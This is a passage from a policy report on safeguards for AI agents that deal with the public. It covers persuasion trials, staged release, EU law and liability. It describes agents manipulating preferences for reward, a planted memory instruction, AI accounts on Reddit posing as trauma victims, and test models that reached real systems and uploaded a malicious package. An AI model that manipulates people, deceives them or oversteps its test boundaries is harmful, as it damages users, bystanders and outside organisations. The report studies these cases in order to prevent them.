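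The effect of false ratings also depends on how the deployer combines ratings. The false ratings lowered the average, but if at least 61 of the 100 honest ratings were four stars or more, the median of all 121 would still be at least four. However, a median can hide a real problem. If two buyers in five gave one star because the agent had sent them to an empty flat, the median might not change.

Memory needs similar limits. A note prompted by a buyer's message could expire when the sale ends unless the owner keeps it. A kept note should retain its source and its "untrusted" label, so that a planted instruction doesn't gain power over time. The agent should save a copy of what the owner reviewed, because a linked document can change. Ash saved a link, and the researcher changed the document behind it. An agent that has 50 conversations a day and writes two notes from each would give its owner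 100 notes to review every evening, so most notes should expire.

A shorter reward horizon removes an agent's incentive to change people for the sake of later rewards, but it can also make the agent careless about the future, as in the clickbait example. If a selling agent's horizon ends at payment, its reward doesn't reflect whether the buyer regrets the purchase the next morning. A deployer could train on single sales and use complaints from later weeks only to withdraw a bad version, never to choose the version that sells most. Even this favours versions whose buyers don't complain, and those buyers may still have been treated badly.

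Designers can also subtract a penalty from an agent's reward when it shifts someone's preferences. The music agent gained 7.2 − 5 = 2.2 by changing its listener's tastes over ten rounds, so a penalty above 2.2 would have deterred it. Over 100 rounds, changing her tastes earns 99 × 0.8 = 79.2 and leaving them alone earns 50, so the penalty would have to exceed 29.2. A fixed penalty that works in a short test can therefore fail in long use. It also penalizes welcome changes, such as a tutor getting a pupil interested in history.

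Training with differential privacy protects against planted data as well as leaks. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one false account can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11% (a factor of e^0.1). For 21 accounts acting together, the limit is a factor of e^2.1, or about 8, so a guarantee that works well against one liar protects poorly against a group. Differential privacy also slows learning.

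### Safeguards that work against each other

An investigator who wants to know why an agent gave out an address needs a log. Microsoft lists an audit trail among the reasons to use FIDES, which records labels and decisions for every call. But the entry "address released to this buyer at 6:10" is also a record about the buyer, who may have no agent of his own and no settings to change. The deployer could log only the decisions and leave out the message text. An investigator could then examine the release of the address, but not the false message "Yep I'm here!", where the fault was in the wording. Keeping the text for 30 days and the decisions for longer is a reasonable compromise, provided a complaint can halt deletion.

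Some privacy tools can't work without keeping records. CAMP keeps a list of the user's real details to detect when they reveal too much in combination, though it discards the substitution table when the session ends. Any filter that catches facts which leak only in combination needs a record of what each recipient has already received. Keeping a separate context for each buyer stops one buyer's secrets from reaching another, but it also prevents the agent from detecting that two buyers are the same person collecting different pieces of information. A deployer can give the checking program access to that history and withhold it from the agent, but somebody must then protect the program's records too.

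Identity checks take away anonymity. Counting one rating per person, or limiting one person's influence on training, requires knowing which accounts belong to the same person. A buyer who is hiding from a violent partner has a good reason not to give her name to buy a keyboard, and she doesn't need to. The seller's agent needs to know that the person asking for the address is the one whose offer Robb accepted, and it can check that using a lasting account number. That number wouldn't help the police find someone who robbed the seller. A platform could hold verified names and keep them from sellers, but this would move the risk to the platform.

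Tight limits also make agents less useful, and owners respond by removing the limits. If the redesigned agent asked Robb before every message, he would have good reason to click "Allow Always" again. So the redesign lets the agent answer questions about the keyboard, haggle above the minimum price and suggest times without asking him. It asks him only once per sale, about the address. Buyers wait a little longer for an answer, and some will go elsewhere.

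## Trials with people and the duties of deployers

Nobody has tried the redesigned keyboard sale on real buyers. A deployer could start with simulated buyers, which cost little and can't get hurt, but they behave only as their designers or the models playing them dictate. In Dezfouli and colleagues' game experiments, an agent trained against the wrong model of human learning was much worse at steering choices. A simulator that models people inaccurately can hide a danger in the same way. Simulated buyers also don't experience the consequences of a sale, such as waiting outside an empty flat or regretting the purchase the next morning.

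Volunteers are more realistic, but they know they are in a study. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), in which University of Zurich researchers summarize their own persuasion trial, argues that experiments with paid, aware participants in artificial settings may not show how persuasion works in ordinary life. The alternative is to test people who don't know about the study, but researchers would then have to let an agent try to covertly manipulate the public to find out whether it can.

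### Consent, debriefing and minimal risk

Informed consent to research must be voluntary and come before the study begins. The EU's AI Act requires it for real-world tests of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. According to SpringLex's copy of *Article 61*, participants must know everything about the test that is relevant to their choice. They can also withdraw at any time without giving a reason, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.61*. These rules would not normally cover an agent that sells keyboards.

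Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the study was about and which of the things they were told were false. It can correct a false belief, but it can't undo a donation or return the time they wasted.

Under US federal research rules, a study has minimal risk if the likely harm and discomfort are no greater than in daily life or routine examinations. An ethics board can waive consent for such a study if the research would be impracticable without the waiver and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, participants must also receive the relevant information afterwards. These rules don't bind a Swiss university, but they are useful for assessing the Zurich trial.

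### The Zurich trial on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta".

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. A general reply used only the post itself. A personalized reply also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 drafts for each post, and a model chose the best in a knockout tournament.

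| Source of the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, general | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Forum users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Personalization raised the rate by only 1.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had inferred sensitive facts about people without their knowledge and gained no measurable benefit from it.

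The comparison with forum users favours the AI, because it sets the best of 16 drafts against every direct reply by a user, including hasty ones. But the personalized replies also did better than 98% of the forum's most successful commenters, so hasty human replies don't explain the whole gap. A larger doubt is that the analysis covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts commented on, because the rest were no longer available. If people who kept their opinions were more likely to delete their posts, the published rates are too high.

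The forum's moderators also found accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The results therefore can't separate the effect of good arguments from that of invented experience. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, so these claims had passed a human review. iAfrica reports that the instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

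The researchers argued that people on this forum ask for opposing views, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the study was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. But the users had asked for arguments from people and had no reason to expect comments from fictional victims. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That approach avoids experimenting on users but gives weaker evidence, because the people in an old discussion can't respond to a new argument.

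Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that a university ethics committee had reviewed the Zurich trial as part of a project of four studies. According to 404 Media, the committee had warned that this study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but it had no legal power to enforce them. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator but maintained that the risks were minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish.

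The university's view of the risks has some merit, because arguing with strangers who may be lying is part of daily life on Reddit. However, a made-up account of rape could distress a survivor who reads it. And the minimal-risk standard covers harm to individuals, whereas much of the damage here was to a community that depends on people believing they are talking to one another. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, and say the researchers failed the people they may have manipulated.

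Even if the risk was minimal, the researchers could have recruited forum members who agreed that, over the next few months, some replies to their posts might come from an AI. An ethics board with the power to stop the study could have forbidden false biographies. Afterwards, the researchers could have shown each participant which replies came from the AI and offered to delete their data. Participants would have been more suspicious than usual, but of human and AI replies alike, so comparing the two would still have been informative.

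The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues was closer to this model because its participants knew they were in a study, although they did not know what the chatbot would argue. In the Zurich trial, forum members learned of the experiment from a public post by the moderators on 26 April 2025, so anyone who had left by then may still not know that they took part.

### When a closed test reaches outsiders

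Tests meant to stay inside the laboratory can also affect people outside it. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

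The organisations affected had no notice of these tests and no chance to refuse. Telling a model that everything around it is simulated also makes the error harder for it to notice, because it can treat any sign of a real company as part of the exercise.

Developers therefore need to enforce the separation outside the model and check it before every run. If one test environment in 1,000 has a faulty barrier, a laboratory that runs 5,000 environments has a 99% chance of at least one open connection (1 − 0.999^5000). A second barrier that fails just as rarely and independently of the first lowers the chance to about 0.5%, but two barriers that rely on the same settings file may fail together. The laboratory should also be able to cut off a run from outside and have someone ready to warn any organisation the model reaches.

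### Four stages of release

Once an agent is ready to deal with people, a deployer can limit the harm from its mistakes by increasing the number of people exposed in stages. For the keyboard sale, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | Who is exposed | What to measure | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody outside the test | Leaks to each recipient, unauthorized actions, success of attacks, different treatment of susceptible users | The agent reaches an outside system or sends an address without confirmation |
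| Consenting volunteers | Sellers and buyers who have both agreed | The same, plus what each side understood, the prices they got and whether they had regrets a week later | A participant suffers harm, or the agent fails in a way the simulation missed |
| Limited public use | A few thousand buyers of cheap goods, who know they are dealing with an agent | Confirmed harms per 10,000 sales, complaints, and problems found in randomly chosen conversations | Harms reach a number fixed in advance, or one serious harm occurs |
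| Wider use | Anyone | The same, by region and group of users, plus changes in the agent's behaviour over time | Harms rise above the accepted rate, or nobody can explain a change in behaviour |

When a stage is stopped, the deployer should return to an earlier version or stage while someone finds the cause. The deployer should set the limits for stopping before the stage begins, because a company that has already announced a launch will be tempted to explain failures away.

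A good result at one stage doesn't show that the agent is safe at the next. If it completes 500 sales among volunteers without wrongly disclosing an address, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, because an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance of the same result (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, it would wrongly disclose about 600 addresses in 100,000 public sales.

In the third stage, buyers have been notified but haven't consented to an experiment. A deployer can reasonably watch for errors in a service that buyers chose to use. But a randomized test of which appeals to guilt or urgency make them pay more is research on persuasion, and the deployer should run it only on volunteers.

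Agents that learn are also difficult to test in stages, because the version that passed one stage may have changed by the next. The simplest solution is to switch off learning during each stage and test every update as a new version. If the agent has to keep learning, the deployer can run it alongside a fixed copy and look for growing differences between the two. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the essential requirements of the EU's AI Act. It recommends that providers start by listing the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

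### How people outside the account can report harm

Suppose a deployer accepts one wrongly disclosed address per 10,000 sales and decides to stop the agent if it confirms four or more in 10,000 sales. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the deployer will still stop the agent by chance about 2% of the time. If the true rate is five times higher, it will stop the agent about 74% of the time, assuming it hears of every case. But if only one victim in five reports the harm, that probability falls to 2%, and the deployer will almost certainly keep using an agent that discloses addresses at five times the accepted rate.

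Counterparts therefore need a way to report harm that doesn't require an account. Each conversation could include a link that connects the buyer to a person at the deployer, provides a case number and saves the relevant messages. The buyer should also be able to stop the agent from contacting them again. Complaints shouldn't go only to the owner, who may be responsible for the harm, or to the agent, which may apologize without fixing the problem.

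Bystanders may not know that an agent has affected them, so a complaint link in the conversation doesn't help them. The deployer can publish a contact address for people who suspect that an agent holds or has shared their data. It also needs to be able to search stored memories for a person who isn't a user. When someone complains, it should ask for only as much proof of identity as it needs to find the record, or the complaint will create a new privacy problem. When the deployer discovers a leak itself, it should notify the bystanders it can identify, such as others living at a disclosed address.

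### Safeguards a deployer can impose alone

The three kinds of deployment that Reid and colleagues distinguish are tiers, set by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. They call the tiers singular governance (one organisation), federated governance (several organisations under shared rules) and open environments, which have no central authority, although some owners may adopt voluntary standards. Here is how the tiers could apply to the safeguards discussed so far:

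| Tier | Example | What the deployer can impose alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | A clinic's booking and billing agents | Permissions, memory limits, message checks and logs for every agent, and a shutdown of the whole system | How patients and staff behave |
| Federated | Buyers' and sellers' agents on a marketplace | Limits on its own agent's data, spending and actions, and withdrawal from the market | Shared identity checks and logs, and penalties for other agents |
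| Open | An agent that answers email from anyone | A narrow set of permitted actions, distrust of every incoming message, and refusal to deal with unverified agents | Proof of who the other party is, and deletion of anything already sent |

An organisation chooses its tier by deciding where its agent may operate. The clinic could enter the open environment by giving its booking agent a public email address, without changing the model. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations mostly used agents internally, where staff or software could check the output, or gave outward-facing agents narrow tasks under strict limits. Consumers can deploy a much less restricted agent without a compliance department's approval.

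The framework mainly covers dealings between agents, and it doesn't directly analyse sales in which both agents act for consumers. Once people are included, even the first tier isn't closed. The clinic can inspect all its agents, but it doesn't govern the patients who write to them, and a patient can lie, misunderstand or mention somebody else's illness. A deployer therefore needs the protections for counterparts and bystanders in every tier.

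### The EU's AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act applies in stages, some of which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed in July. The dates that matter most for agents dealing with people are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
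| Human oversight of high-risk uses such as hiring (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products (Article 14) | 2 August 2028 |

The Act doesn't define "agent", but ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reports that the European Commission considers agents covered. The Commission describes its regulatory thinking on them as preliminary.

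Article 50 of the AI Act would have changed the start of the keyboard sale if it had taken place in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, the provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction, unless this is obvious. The provider here would be Meta. The Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than this report has so far, to mean someone who uses an AI system under their own authority and not just for personal purposes. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that private use doesn't make someone a deployer, so a person selling an old keyboard would not count. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

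Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2026, an agent that acts autonomously must also disclose whom it acts for and repeat this at key steps such as authorisation, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Calling it an "assistant" is not enough. An earlier draft, which Greenberg Traurig summarized, expressly covered third parties whom the agent meets during a task. But the duty doesn't cover communication between machines, so if a buyer's agent reads the seller's messages, the buyer may never learn that the seller used an agent too.

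Article 14 will require that overseers of high-risk systems can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. The European Commission's *Article 14* page also lists awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Knowing about this bias may not be enough to resist it, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does too little about causes of the bias in a system's design and the setting where people use it. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, identifies the belief that automation doesn't influence human judgement as a flawed assumption about oversight.

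### Is the ban on manipulation too narrow?

*Prohibited practices*, by Germany's regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the conditions for the main ban in Article 5. The ban applies when someone markets or uses an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely.

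Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, according to the Commission's guidelines, the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even if neither the provider nor the deployer intended to manipulate anyone. It could therefore cover an agent that learned to manipulate people by trial and error, although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude one. Providers and deployers can avoid the ban if the effect was incidental and they had taken suitable precautions.

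The requirement of significant harm is more restrictive. Suppose a selling agent invents rival buyers and gets an extra $5 from each of a million people. Together they lose $5 million, but few would call their own loss significant. The guidelines take scale and cumulative effects into account, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the effects on individuals must still be material and significant. The last weeks of the Zurich trial fell after the ban took effect, but the trial would probably have escaped it too, because changing someone's mind on a forum is rarely a significant harm in itself.

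Critics can also point to influence that causes harm only later, or harm that can't be seen in any single decision. Franklin and colleagues wanted the law to cover preferences for this reason. They also wanted it to protect people's whole psychological profile, including how suggestible they are, but the final list of vulnerabilities is much narrower. The second ban would not cover an assistant that seeks out users who respond to flattery unless their weakness came from something on that list, such as age.

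Defenders of the threshold can reply that a complete ban should apply only to serious wrongs. Without the threshold, the ban might cover a great deal of ordinary advertising, and other laws already deal with smaller harms. EU consumer law, for example, requires only that a commercial practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a purchase. That test would probably cover a company's invented rival buyers, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the average consumer is a poor standard for a message tailored to one person.

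The defence works fairly well for companies that sell to consumers. It is weaker for political persuasion, sales between private people, and gradual changes in what someone wants, where consumer law may offer little help. Lawmakers could let regulators add up small harms when one system uses the same method to harm many people. This would be more targeted than lowering the threshold for everyone.

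### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers agents whatever their risk category under the AI Act. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

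Rejecting a tenant would probably count as a significant effect under Article 22 of the GDPR if a landlord's AI agent did it, but setting the price of a keyboard is unlikely to. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that "significant effect" is broader than "significant harm" in the AI Act, and that political targeting could have a significant effect without causing significant harm. Article 22 may still apply when a person merely clicks "approve" on an automated decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

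Bystanders have rights under the GDPR, but those rights are hard to exercise. Suppose Ben emailed his friend Ana about his debts, and she later connected her mailbox to an agent. The regulation exempts purely personal activities, so Ana probably has no duties under it. The company running the agent doesn't share her exemption. If it uses Ben's data for its own purposes, such as training, it needs a legal basis, and Ana can't consent on Ben's behalf. The company could claim a legitimate interest, which it must weigh against Ben's interests. If Ben had written about an illness, a legitimate interest would not be enough, because health data need a further justification, such as his explicit consent.

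A company that obtains a person's data from someone else must normally tell that person within a month, unless doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A company whose agents read millions of mailboxes will be tempted to rely on this exception. Ben could ask for his data or object to its use, but he would first need to know that Ana has an agent.

### Rules and guidance elsewhere

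Since 2019, California has prohibited using an undisclosed bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, with the intent to deceive them about the content and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. The law covers the right kinds of situation, but it may not apply to someone who carelessly lets an agent pass as human, because it requires intent. The EU's duty to inform people applies regardless of intent.

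Other governments have begun with guidance. Reid and colleagues recommend two 2026 documents to organisations that run agents: Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Singapore's voluntary framework advises organisations to limit an agent's powers and access before use, and to decide in advance which steps need human approval.

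### Who answers for an agent's act

An agent has no money and can't be a defendant, so the law has to assign its acts to a person or organisation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal held the company responsible for everything on its website, rejecting what was in effect an argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

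That case involved one company and its own chatbot. In the keyboard sale, the owner gave a broad permission, and the deployer designed both the permission and the reply template. A reasonable approach would let the buyer turn first to the owner, since the agent made the appointment in the owner's name. The owner could then recover the loss from the deployer if a confusing prompt or faulty software had caused it. Someone who never dealt with the owner, such as a flatmate whose address leaked, should be able to go directly to the deployer. Meta could fix a misleading prompt for every seller at once, while sellers would each have to discover the problem themselves.

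New EU product liability rules explicitly cover software and make it easier to claim against its maker. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help a seller who got a low price or a buyer who wasted an evening. Someone whose address was leaked might instead have a claim under the GDPR, which allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss.

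When several agents are involved, the injured person may not be able to show whose agent caused the harm. Reid and colleagues point out that some failures arise from the interaction between agents, with no single agent at fault. They argue that each agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the limits placed on it. Otherwise, a buyer without access to shared logs could face two companies that each blame the other's agent, and be unable to prove either wrong.
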